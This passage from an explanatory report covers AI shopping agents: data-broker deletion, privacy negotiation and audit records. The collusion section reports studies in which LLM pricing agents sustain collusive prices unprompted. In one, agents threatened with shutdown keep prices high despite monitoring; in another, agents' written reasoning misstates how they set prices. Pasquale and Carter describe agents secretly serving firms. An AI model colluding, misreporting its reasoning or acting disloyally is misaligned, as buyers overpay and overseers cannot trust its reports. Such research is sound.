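Asking brokers one by one has worked badly. In 2020, Consumer Reports had volunteers ask 214 brokers to stop selling their data. For 42.5% of the brokers, at least one of three testers couldn't find the opt-out link. In *Consumer Beware!* (2025), van Kempen and colleagues asked all 543 brokers then on California's register what data they held. More than 40% never replied. Many of those that did reply asked for personal details to verify the request, including details they hadn't previously had. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026) cites reporters who found 35 brokers whose deletion pages carried code to keep the pages out of Google's results.

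Paying a service to remove personal data doesn't guarantee its removal either. In 2024 Consumer Reports tested services that remove people's listings from people-search sites, which publish addresses and phone numbers. Within four months the services had removed only 35% of the listings. Manual requests removed 70%, though the best two services did nearly as well.

California residents can now use a single request to have data brokers delete their data. *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), by the state privacy regulator CalPrivacy, explains the system, which is called the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform. A resident enters details such as her email address, and the platform turns them into hashes, which don't reveal the original text. Since 1 August 2026, more than 600 brokers have had to download these hashes, compare them with their own records and delete any matches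 within 45 days. They must repeat the process regularly, which matters because brokers constantly acquire new data.

The matching will fail if a broker knows the woman only by her phone's advertising identifier and she has not entered it, since entering it is optional. Trackers can also get around deletion by recognising a browser from its technical features and restoring an identifier that the user had erased, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe.

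So far, the results mostly show demand. More than 300,000 people had signed up by June, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026). CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) confirmed in October that brokers were processing requests, but the regulator doesn't seem to have published how many records they found or deleted. Users can look up each broker's response, but the brokers report these themselves, and CalPrivacy's *Check DROP status* (2026) warns that updates can take up to 90 days. An independent test would be better evidence, and The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers in June to help with one.

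Brokers have a strong reason to comply. Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live* reports a possible fine of $200 per request for each day of delay, and 345,000 sign-ups. A broker that held data on all of those people and did nothing for 30 days could owe 345,000 × $200 × 30, or about $2.1 billion. No regulator is likely to collect that much. For comparison, Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports a $36,400 fine against a broker that registered late.

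The platform would remove only some of the woman's data. She gave the dealer her data herself, so it isn't a broker in this case and she has to write to it separately. Californian law also exempts data covered by the federal rules on consumer reports, so the file an insurer consults may remain.

### What agents could add

An agent could attach conditions to each message. With the delivery date, for example, it could send three fields: use this to quote for delivery, delete it 30 days after the sale, and pass it only to the carrier. The dealer's software could apply these automatically, which is much easier than searching old conversations for anything sensitive. But if the conditions arrive with the data, the dealer has the data before agreeing to them, which is the same flaw as in the advertising framework. The agent should send the conditions first and release the data only after the dealer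 returns a signed acceptance. The user would then have a promise to enforce, although she might never learn that the dealer had broken it.

Machine-readable privacy terms have failed before. Under P3P, a W3C standard from 2002, websites described their privacy practices in code that browsers could read. Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) found errors in the short form of these policies on 11,176 of 33,139 websites. Some sites had apparently copied code that got their cookies past Internet Explorer's filter, whether or not it matched their practices. Nobody was checking that the policies were true, so it was easiest for sites to publish one the browser would accept.

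Under IEEE 7012, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, the user proposes the terms instead of the firm. The user's agent chooses from a short list of standard agreements kept by an independent non-profit, the firm's agent accepts or declines, and both keep an identical record. Because the list is short, the firm does not have to assess thousands of individual demands. The result is meant to be a contract, which would give it more force than Do Not Track had. But firms can decline, and no large retailer seems to have committed to accepting these agreements.

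In *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, Pasquale and Carter (2025) also doubt that firms will negotiate over privacy. They expect agents to be more useful for turning down bad terms automatically. The user would describe her preferences in a short interview, and the agent would apply them to each new proposal. An earlier system they cite, CLAUDETTE, detected about 80% of potentially unfair clauses after training on only 50 contracts, and current models should do much better. But declining doesn't help the user if the firm then refuses service. California already forbids businesses to retaliate against people who use their privacy rights, and Pasquale and Carter suggest a similar rule to protect existing customers who reject new terms. The woman is better off if ten dealers stock the refrigerator, because her agent can buy from one that accepts her terms.

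After the sale, the agent could ask the dealer for a signed deletion receipt stating what it deleted, when, and which other companies it told to do the same. A receipt can't prove that no copy remains, but it commits the dealer to a specific claim, which would matter if the data turned up later. To make this easier to detect, the agent could give each shop a different email address. If a broker's file contains the address that only the dealer had, the woman knows where the file came from. Her agent would also have to submit those addresses to California's platform, which can't match a record by an email address she never entered.

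Agents are well suited to exercising rights, since the work is mostly sending forms, waiting 45 days and filing complaints. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* covers requests made in 2024, before the state had a single platform for them. An executive at Cuebiq, a location data company, attributed its huge number of requests partly to those its partners passed along. People evidently use these rights far more when software sends the requests. But an agent that wrote to every broker would give hundreds of them new details about the user for their identity checks. It would do better to use the state's platform for brokers and write individually only to companies it has dealt with. It can do this more precisely than a human customer could, because it can look up exactly what it told the dealer and ask for the message about the insulin by date.

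### Privacy agents that serve the firms

Pasquale and Carter warn that companies that depend on personal data could build such agents themselves. If the law made it harder to hide consent in long terms, these companies could jointly promote free "privacy" agents that accept most of what the companies ask for. These agents could play down the risks of a clause, or collect data themselves while claiming to need it to explain the terms. Some of the firms that run app stores also profit from data, so they could rank lenient agents above strict ones. Pasquale and Carter compare this to search engines, which at first clearly separated advertisements from results but gradually blurred the distinction. They give no example of such an agent in use, but companies that profit from data have a clear incentive to build one.

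A loyal agent could also sell the woman's data too cheaply. If the dealer offers $5 off for the right to reuse the conversation, an agent told to get the lowest price may accept. Each deal looks sensible by itself, but the dealer ends up with a valuable collection of data for very little money. Pasquale and Carter suggest that firms should have to pay people about two thirds of what their data is worth, and concede that this value is contestable. The rule would not help someone who later pays more for life insurance. A simpler safeguard is to bar the agent from trading health information for a discount unless the user has specifically agreed.

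They propose to counter disloyal agents with licences that require proof of safeguards against bias, a legal duty to act in the user's interest, and agents that governments build or subsidise. They also mention a European proposal to make providers disclose conflicts of interest, but note that people who don't read privacy terms may not read the disclosure either. A licence would need a test, and the paired test for commissions would adapt well. The agent would receive the same data-sharing clause twice, once from a company that pays its provider and once from a company that doesn't.

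## Detecting collusion between sellers' agents

Competing offers were the woman's best protection in bargaining. If the lowest prices three dealers would accept were $600, $640 and $700, she would pay just under $640. If their agents all held the price at $790, she would pay about $150 more, even if her own agent kept her secrets and stayed under her limit. She would be unlikely to notice, because three similar quotes look like the normal market price.

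### Agreements, shared suppliers and tacit collusion

Sellers can agree on a price and let software carry out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with rivals in this way. Customers paid more because the sellers in the group would not undercut each other.

Sellers can also hire the same company to set their prices, without contacting each other. Suppose one company runs the pricing agents of the $600 and $640 dealers. It can keep the $640 dealer's quote at $700, so that the $600 dealer wins the sale at just under $700 and the woman pays about $60 more. If the company also sets the third dealer's prices, little except her own limit keeps the price down.

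In tacit collusion, each seller's agent keeps its price high because it has learned that if it cuts its price, the others will cut theirs. The buyer pays as much as she would to a cartel, but the sellers have no agreement or shared supplier, so an investigator will have only their prices as evidence.

Explicit and tacit collusion are harder to tell apart when agents write to each other. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) has rules for classifying messages between selling agents. A message counts as explicit collusion if it proposes or accepts specific terms for what the sellers offer customers, such as a minimum price, and would harm customers or excluded competitors. A hint counts as tacit collusion if a reasonable competitor would change its retail strategy because of it. The rules classify pooling orders from a wholesaler and discussing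 wholesale costs as neutral. Classifying cost discussions this way seems lenient, because two dealers that know each other's costs can align their prices more easily.

### Agencies that bid for rivals

Search advertising is a well-studied case of a shared supplier. Companies bid for ad space beside search results, and many leave the bidding to an agency that also works for their competitors.

*From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2019) gives a simple example of how an agency bidding for two competitors can lower the price. Three advertisers bid $4, $3 and $1 for one space, and the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the first advertiser pays $3. If one agency bids for the first two, it can lower the $3 bid to $1 or leave it out. The first advertiser still wins but pays $1.

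Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020), in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, showed in theory that an agency trying to maximise its clients' total profit ends up bidding much as a cartel would, even if the clients don't ask it to. Competition between several agencies reduces the damage in some cases and makes it worse in others.

*Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues, 2021) tested whether agencies coordinate their clients' bids, using a large search engine's internal records from 2010 and 2011. It examined 71 popular search terms for which exactly two advertisers shared an agency. For 55% of the terms, coordination explained the bids better than competition did. Coordination cost the search engine at most 5.3% to 10.4% of its revenue from these auctions. About three quarters of the loss came from advertisers outside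 the agency, which lowered their bids once they faced less competition.

Decarolis and Rovigatti later studied nearly 40 million Google auctions from 2014 to 2017, when seven agency networks handled most large advertisers. They estimated that the average increase in concentration from agency mergers cut Google's revenue by about 11% in the short run, but Google has since changed its auctions.

Google was the loser here, and Decarolis and Rovigatti see some merit in a counterweight to its power. When competing shops share an agent supplier, their customers pay more instead. Both papers consider the agencies' conduct generally lawful in the United States and the EU, because an agency is an independent company making its own decisions. That changes if advertisers hire it to coordinate with each other.

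### The deal between Google and Facebook

An actual contract between two large bidders also proved hard to challenge. In September 2018, Facebook agreed to bid in Google's advertising auctions, in a deal that Google reportedly code-named "Jedi Blue". Many publishers were then using header bidding, which collects live bids from several exchanges at once, and Google saw it as a threat. Sixteen American states and Puerto Rico alleged that Facebook had agreed to cut back on header bidding in return for special advantages from Google. If so, publishers would have received less for their ad space.

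Google gave Facebook favourable terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* (2022). Facebook had 300 milliseconds to answer a bid request, while other bidders had 160. It paid a fee of 10% on the first $500 million it spent and 5% above that. In return, it committed to a minimum annual spend, which could rise to $500 million. According to an internal Facebook document, Google wanted the deal "to kill header bidding."

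Judge Kevin Castel dismissed the claim anyway. The 48-page contract did not restrict header bidding, and the documents did not show Facebook offering to give it up or Google demanding that it do so. Facebook had used its size to get a good price, and Google had wanted a large customer. These were ordinary business reasons to sign, so the court saw no reason to infer a secret promise. It also rejected a claim that the contract limited competition for advertising space in apps. Bloomberg Law's *Google Sheds Some of Rumble's Claims in Ad Exchange Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the same judge rejected a similar claim by the video platform Rumble in January 2026.

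European regulators didn't get further. The European Commission opened a case in March 2022 and closed it that December because the evidence "did not confirm its initial concerns," according to the statement reposted by IEU Monitoring. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) dropped its case without clearing Google and Meta. Its *Investigation into suspected anti-competitive agreement between Google and Meta* (2023) cites administrative priorities, and the CMA continued to examine the deal as a possible abuse of Google's dominance.

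The investigators in this case had a signed contract and internal documents. They would have much less evidence in a case involving two pricing programs that have never exchanged a message.

### How two programs can keep a price high

Suppose two dealers, A and B, buy the same refrigerator for $600 and sell it for either $800 or $740. Ten customers a day buy from whichever is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The daily profits are:

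| | B charges $800 | B charges $740 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $800** | $1,000 each | A earns $0, B earns $1,400 |
| **A charges $740** | A earns $1,400, B earns $0 | $700 each |

If the dealers competed only once, each would charge $740, because that earns more whatever the other charges. But they compete every day, and each can react to the other's price from the day before.

Many early experiments used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how much each price is worth in each situation. The situation here is yesterday's pair of prices. After each day, the program moves the entry for the price it chose part of the way towards

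today's profit + *g* × (the best value in the table for tomorrow's situation),

where *g* is the weight it gives to the future. At first it tries prices more or less at random. Suppose *g* is 0.9, and B's program has come to answer a price of $740 by charging $740 from then on. If A also stays at $740, that future is worth 700 / (1 − 0.9) = $7,000. Undercutting B today is therefore worth 1,400 + 0.9 × 7,000 = $7,700 to A. Staying at $800 is worth 1,000 / (1 − 0.9) = $10,000, so A's program stays there. Every customer pays $60 extra, though nobody programmed either dealer's software to collude.

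The high price lasts only if the sellers are patient enough, which here means *g* above 4/7, or about 0.57. At *g* = 0.5, undercutting is worth $2,100 and keeping the high price only $2,000, so the high price collapses. A's program must also be able to detect a price cut, either by seeing B's price or by losing its own customers.

High prices aren't inevitable even for patient programs. If both have settled at $740, neither gains by raising its price alone. The arithmetic shows that either price can last, but it takes experiments to find out which one a given pair of programs will reach.

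### From petrol stations to language models

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues published the best-known early simulation, in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. The programs reached prices well above the competitive level without communicating. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior.

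Later researchers found that such results depend heavily on how the programs learn. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Abada and Lambin suggesting that some apparent collusion comes from poor exploration. A program that stops experimenting too early may never discover that a lower price would earn more. Customers still overpay when this happens, but better software could fix the problem.

The strongest evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues compared stations' profit margins before and after they apparently adopted it. Margins didn't rise at stations without local competitors. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software, by 28% in the 2020 version of the study, and the increase took about a year to appear. One would expect this pattern if the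 programs were learning not to undercut each other. But the researchers couldn't observe the software at work, and they had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in how they set prices.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer were the first to test language models in a market of this kind. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they asked whether pricing agents would reach high prices without being told to collude. The agents did, and according to later accounts they may do so faster than the older programs. Rewording the instructions changed the size of the price increase but did not eliminate it.

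In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five seller agents and five buyer agents trade an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Sellers valued each lot at $80 and buyers valued it at $100, so a competitive price would be about $90. When the sellers could message each other, they asked for higher and more similar prices, but the average trade price was only $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The sellers who could message each other also earned less in total.

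A message from the chief executive telling the sellers' agents to keep margins healthy or be shut down had a much larger effect, raising the average price to $96.26. Without that threat, a warning that an overseer was reading the agents' messages lowered the average to $86.24. With both the threat and the warning, it was $96.16, so monitoring had almost no effect when the agents were under pressure to protect margins. The experiment used 2025 models in an imaginary exchange, but many real companies do tell their staff to protect margins.

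Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers more systematically in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their agents, most of which ran on the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, set prices over many rounds. They saw their own sales and profit but weren't told how demand worked. A "patient" agent was told to maximise profit over a long period, while a "short-sighted" one focused on the immediate result.

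| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2–8% |

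If the competitive price of the woman's refrigerator is $640, a 22% increase would cost her about $141. The simulated market is too simple to predict what an actual dealer would charge, since it used an equation in place of shoppers and the product had no brand, stock or delivery date, so the comparisons between rows are more useful than the percentages.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. In such a market, most older learning programs eventually compete prices down to nearly cost, but language models sometimes didn't. Agents that set one price each round, after reading the full history of their own and their rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and chose a range of prices only every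 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive level when they faced copies of themselves. The difference came from how the seller had set up its agent, so an auditor who checks only the model and the instructions could miss it.

Markets where programs set the prices can take a long time to become competitive. With older programs that learned only from their own results, it took a median of 600,000 rounds, or 68 years at one price change per hour.

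### When the platform and the sellers exploit the same weakness

All of these experiments concern sellers that compete with each other. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) instead examines a marketplace and its sellers. The marketplace decides which products appear at the top, and the sellers write the descriptions. Shopping agents tend to favour products near the top and can fall for persuasive wording, so the marketplace and the sellers can each profit from one of these biases without contacting the other.

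In Affonso's simulation, six sellers offer products of different quality through one platform. Q-learning programs choose how the platform ranks products, how sellers describe them, and what sellers pay for prominence. Affonso measures harm by how far buyers' surplus, here the quality of what they get minus its price, falls below its level in a market that ranks by quality and has plain descriptions.

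| Who learns to exploit the shopping agent | Change in buyers' surplus |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both, if the effects simply added up | −17.4% |
| Both, as simulated | −37.1% |

The sellers' efforts help buyers as long as the platform ranks by quality, because better sellers earn higher margins and can spend more on their descriptions. When the platform ranks by payment instead, the seller of a poor product can buy the top position and win sales with a persuasive description. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

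The shopping agent in this simulation is a formula, not a working language model, that adds up quality, price and several biases. Affonso took the sizes of those biases from tests of models available in 2025, so the result shows what would happen if agents were still that biased. Position bias alone caused a 29.4% loss, but buyers ended up 10.3% better off than in the fair market when only the descriptions could sway the agent. A provider could probably prevent most of the damage by shuffling listings before its model reads them.

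Collusion is too strong a word for this, because neither party reacts to the other, and each would exploit the agent even if the other did nothing. But Affonso is right that competition law would be hard to apply, since the parties have no agreement and aren't competitors. Consumer protection law seems a better fit because it can treat a misleading ranking as unfair in itself.

### Why watching one seller is not enough

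Suppose two dealers each offer a discount on half of all days. If they choose their days independently, neither offers one on ½ × ½ = 25% of days, so a buyer can find a discount on the other 75%. If they always choose the same days, she can find one on only 50%. Each dealer's own record looks the same in both cases, so an inspector who studied only one dealer could not tell that buyers had lost discounts.

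More generally, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that a test of one seller's prices can miss coordination entirely, however much data it has, whereas a test that compares sellers can detect it. In the example, even ten days of records from both dealers would be informative, because independent dealers would match on all ten days only about once in 1,000 times.

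The two dealers' discounts could still fall on the same days for innocent reasons, such as weekends or a manufacturer's promotion. A fair test has to remove the movements that public information explains, then check whether the remaining ones match. Xu and colleagues did this for agents built on 20 models from 19 developers, measuring the match by a correlation, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. Two agents that ran on the same model under different instructions had an average correlation of 0.053, while agents on different models had practically none. Sharing a model therefore created only a very weak link in this test.

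In 77,684 bids from real automated auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, even the bids of presumably honest bidders were so correlated that a test would have to ignore correlations below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81 to keep false alarms to 5%. Such a test would miss a correlation of 0.053, and collecting more data wouldn't help.

Xu and colleagues therefore suggest counting the independent decision-makers in a market. In the Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators, and grouping them by operator raised a standard measure of market concentration by 247.5%. A buyer's agent could similarly group dealers that use the same pricing company. If four of ten dealers share one, the ten quotes come from at most seven independent sources.

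The study of advertising agencies shows that comparing bidders can reveal collusion when the data is good. The researchers often couldn't tell from a single auction whether two clients' bids were coordinated, but they could from repeated auctions for the same search term. They had every winning bidder's identity, bid and agency, which outsiders normally can't get.

### What might bring prices down

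One buyer with three quotes has too little data to run these tests. A marketplace could run them because it sees every seller's prices, but if it takes a percentage of each sale, it may have little reason to act against high prices. An agent provider could also pool the quotes its users receive, and a regulator could combine data from several providers. Because the competitive price is known only in simulations, analysts should look for changes over time, such as margins that rise soon after the last local dealer adopts a pricing tool.

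Reading the agents' written reasoning is a poor way to detect collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers, and compared the models' written reasoning with what actually moved their prices. The most collusive model's reasoning openly stated its intention to cooperate, but was unreliable about how it set prices. The model with the most reliable account of its pricing still charged more than the competitive price. A monitor would catch some agents by reading their reasoning, but couldn't infer from an accurate explanation that a price was competitive.

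**Limits on shared data.** In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, unequal access to market data cut the price increase from 22% to 7%. In *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect among simulated advertisers. The advertisers' programs coordinated on low bids when they could see each other's bids, and hiding rivals' bids raised the platform's revenue by 22%. However, some of Bichler and colleagues' results suggest the opposite effect. Certain older programs became competitive much faster when they could see a rival's price, because they could work out what every other price would have earned.

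The best target is probably confidential data that a pricing company pools from its clients, since customers gain little from sellers sharing it. Public prices are a worse target because shops can't hide them from rivals without also hiding them from shoppers.

Telling each dealer the best offer so far, as advised earlier, pushes the price down if the dealers compete. But if they are avoiding competition, it shows them exactly who cut the price and by how much. A buyer's agent that suspects this should ask for sealed final offers and keep them private, though private quotes also make it easier for a dealer to charge the user more than other customers.

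Having sellers use different models does not reliably prevent collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, a language model paired with a Q-learning program mostly failed to sustain high prices, but a large and a small version of similar models sustained them almost as well as two equal models. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Bichler and colleagues also found mixed markets in which one agent kept returning to a high price while the other stayed slightly below it, and both stayed above cost. A rule that dealers must use different brands of model could therefore achieve very little.

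Instructions might be an easier way to change an agent's behaviour. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. A careful company could add such an instruction today, but Agrawal and colleagues' experiment suggests that a demand for higher margins could easily override it.

**Getting more offers** is the only one of these remedies that the woman's agent can carry out by itself. With five sellers, prices in Keppo and colleagues' market were only 3% above the competitive level, but three sellers were worse for buyers than two. Extra offers also don't help if they come from the same few decision-makers, and to get each one, her agent has to tell another company about her refrigerator. It makes sense for the agent to look first for dealers that set their own prices, or for a different refrigerator model that would fit the same gap.

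An agent provider with millions of users could also bargain for many of them at once, as the advertising agencies did. Sellers would then have more to gain by undercutting each other. But the provider would become a powerful intermediary, and users would get the savings only if it passed them on.

### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US federal law against cartels, applies only when firms act jointly. It is ordinarily legal for each dealer to watch the others and decide on its own to keep its price at $790. EU law also requires some coordination, but courts can infer it from fairly little evidence. In a 2016 case about Eturas, a Lithuanian travel booking system, the operator had messaged travel agencies that it was capping discounts at 3%. The EU Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination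 unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. A firm whose agent receives a similar proposal could be in the same position, even if no employee reads it.

Enforcement has been most active where competitors share a supplier. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on rents and leases, and that it used this data to recommend prices to all of them. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would bar RealPage from using rivals' confidential data to calculate a rent, and would let it train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to change features that discouraged rent cuts and accept a monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing. The restriction on data fits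 the experiments reasonably well, but it applies to only one company in one industry.

Sellers aren't liable for collusion just because they use the same software. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court in the Perplexity case, ruled for a group of Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing tool. On appeal, the guests who sued didn't allege that the hotels had agreed with each other or pooled confidential data through the tool.

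California has gone further with AB 325, in force since January 2026. The law covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more parties that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or terms. It forbids using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing another business into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends. It also makes cases under the state's competition law easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

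AB 325 might reach a supplier that pressures dealers to follow its agent's prices. It would be much harder to use against three dealers whose separate agents have each learned not to undercut the others. It is hard to say whether the law should cover those dealers, because competing shops have always matched each other's public prices. Similar costs can also produce similar prices, and a ban on parallel pricing could punish a dealer for matching a price cut. A more workable rule would target what the firm controls. For example, it could require the firm to test its agent against likely rivals before using it, and to change the setup if prices stay high and neither costs nor demand explain why.

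## Keeping records and auditing them

Requiring dealers to test their agents for collusion helps only if someone can check the results, and someone also needs to check the woman's own agent. Both checks require a reliable record of what the software did. Advertisers, with help from lawyers and data scientists, have spent more than a decade trying to get such records from their suppliers.

### Following the advertising money

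ISBA, which represents British advertisers, asked the accounting firm PwC to measure how much of ISBA members' spending on programmatic advertising reached the websites that showed the ads. ISBA's *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020) covers 15 large advertisers and 12 publishers. PwC found 267 million ads that these advertisers had placed with these publishers, but could trace only 31 million of them (12%) through every company in between. Publishers received an average of 51% of the money spent on the traced ads. Identifiable fees took another 34%, and PwC couldn't account for the remaining 15%.

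PwC listed hidden fees, resale between technology companies, currency conversion and gaps in the data as possible causes of the 15%, so it wasn't necessarily missing money. On individual routes from advertiser to publisher, the unexplained share ranged from 0% to 86%.

In PwC's second study, published in January 2023, the unexplained share had fallen to 3%. Mi3 attributes this to more standardised data, better access to detailed logs and clearer contracts. Publishers' share had risen by 8 points, according to *Publishers praise programmatic progress, but now urge scrutiny of the long tail* (McCarthy, 2023). But critics pointed out that the industry still couldn't match 96% of ads from end to end.

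In the United States, the Association of National Advertisers (ANA) took more than three years to plan and complete its *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023). According to the study, 67 companies wanted to join, 44 completed the legal steps, and only 21 took part. Of every $1,000 they put into buying platforms, $710 reached sellers. Only $360 paid for ads that passed some basic quality tests, such as whether a real person could have seen the ad and whether the site existed mainly to carry advertising.

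In its main findings, ANA reports an unexplained share of zero and concludes that the earlier gap came from missing data. According to a footnote, however, two technology platforms processed the records, and one found no gap while the other found a gap of 17%. The platforms agreed closely on most fees, but ANA based its breakdown of costs only on figures from the platform that found no gap.

ANA now publishes quarterly updates. In August, ANA (2026) reported that 45.1% of spending had gone to ads that passed the quality tests, and called this a record. But ANA (2025) had given 47.1% for the third quarter of 2025, so ANA has presumably recalculated the older figure. The 2025 release also described the 47.1% as the share "reaching publishers," up 11 points since 2023. That increase is measured from the 36% that passed the quality tests in 2023, while the share that reached sellers has barely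 changed.

| Study | Advertisers | Share reaching sellers | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISBA, 2020 | 15 | 51% | 15% |
| ISBA, second study | Not comparable | Up 8 points | 3% |
| ANA, 2023 | 21 | 71% | 0% or 17%, depending on the platform |
| ANA, first quarter of 2026 | 66 | 74% | None shown |
| ANA, second quarter of 2026 | Not given | 73% | None shown |

The British and American shares aren't directly comparable, because ISBA deducts agency fees and ANA doesn't.

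Advertisers who could see where their money went apparently stopped buying some of the worst ad space. Sites built mainly to carry ads took 15% of spending in the 2023 study but only 1.1% in early 2026, according to ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026). Streaming television, which has no such sites, made up almost half of the spending ANA tracked in that quarter, but its growth alone would have lowered the share only to about 8%.

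The audited firms weren't typical. PwC described its sample as the most premium part of the market. Only 19% of the participating advertisers' ads ran with the participating publishers, and PwC traced about 2% of the ads those advertisers bought. ANA's participants had volunteered, and ANA describes them as highly engaged in protecting their brands and spending. Even among these volunteers, 52.3% of spending by the better half of advertisers went to ads of acceptable quality in the latest quarter, compared with 31.1% for the worse half. Companies that never ask for their records probably do even worse.

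### What stood in the auditors' way

The first obstacle was incompatible records. One company wrote a date as 11.01.20 and another as 1581900137000. Companies recorded revenue under different names, some in pounds and others in dollars. Some kept a line for every ad, while others kept only totals, which nobody can match to individual ads afterwards.

Contracts also blocked access. Up to four companies had to approve the release of a single data set, and some intermediaries didn't know whose permission they needed. These problems delayed the first British study by nine months. In the American study, only 52% of the advertisers had contracts giving them direct access to their buying platform's data, according to Reed Smith, the law firm that advised ANA.

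The intermediaries could also refuse to cooperate. The Trade Desk, Amazon and Yahoo, three leading buying platforms, declined to take part in ANA's 2023 study, and several exchanges, including Google's, declined or didn't deliver in time. An audit that depends on cooperation covers the companies that expect to look good. Access has improved since then. Suppliers granted it to 21 of 39 advertisers in the third quarter of 2025 and to 66 of 86 in the first quarter of 2026.

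Agents could repeat these problems. Digiday's *Publishers and advertisers face new AI agent oversight hurdles* reports that the software that companies use to coordinate agents often includes logs and audit trails, but agents can still pass tasks along with nobody accountable for the result. Logs can also misidentify visitors. In tests by the analytics firm TollBit, visits from Perplexity's Comet browser looked like those of a person using Chrome, so a website would have recorded the agent as human.

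### What to record about a purchase

Agreeing on a record format before the first sale takes much less work than reconciling a billion lines afterwards. No standard seems to cover everything an auditor would need, but a usable record of the refrigerator purchase could have seven parts.

| Part | Example | Who holds it | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | $900 limit, two models, three dealers | User, provider, payment company | User |
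| Offers seen | Every listing and quote, in the order the model read them | User, provider | Provider |
| Messages | The conversation with the dealer | Both sides | Both sides |
| Data disclosed | Width, postcode, a health detail, and who received each | User, provider | Provider |
| Payments to the provider | $63.20 from the seller, or "none" | User, provider, seller | Provider and seller |
| Reasons given | "Model B is quieter" | User, provider | Provider |
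| Final terms | Model, $895 total, delivery day, returns | Everyone involved | Both sides |

The provider should also note the version of the model and the instructions it was running under, because otherwise nobody can repeat the decision.

The record should include the rejected offers, which matter as much as the accepted one. If it contains only the refrigerator the agent bought, an auditor can't tell that a cheaper one was on the list, or that the provider had removed it. The dealer should not receive the rejected offers, since they contain competitors' quotes, or the user's spending limit.

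The seller has to sign the entry on payments because a provider that hides a commission will also leave it out of its own log. If the provider's entry says "none" and the seller's accounts show a payment of $63.20, the auditor has found a discrepancy. PwC used the same method when it compared the winning bids that buying platforms had recorded with the revenue that selling platforms had recorded.

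Each side's software can turn every message into a hash, as AP2 does with a checkout, and both sides can sign the list of hashes at the end. If the dealer later deletes its promise of free collection, the dealer's copy will no longer match the signed list. The woman can also show an auditor the message about the width without showing the one about her insulin. The software should add a random number to each message before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short message such as "yes" and check the guess against the hash.

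### Why not keep everything

A full transcript would make an auditor's work easier, but it would put in one place everything the earlier protections try to keep apart. It would record her illness, her limit, her deadline and every fact the agent considered and held back. Someone could steal it, or a court could order the provider to hand it over. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. The court lifted that order in the autumn, but later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

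Different parts of the record therefore need to be kept for different lengths of time. The mandate, the payments and the final terms contain little intimate information, and the woman may need them for as long as she has rights over a faulty refrigerator, which in the EU is at least two years. The provider could delete the text of the messages once the return period is over and no dispute is open, perhaps after 90 days, and keep only the signed hashes. Auditors would then have to draw their samples every month or two, before the text is deleted. The log of disclosures can list "health detail, message 4" without repeating the detail. Users should be able to keep their own copies longer, preferably somewhere the provider can't read them.

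### Whether to believe the agent's reasons

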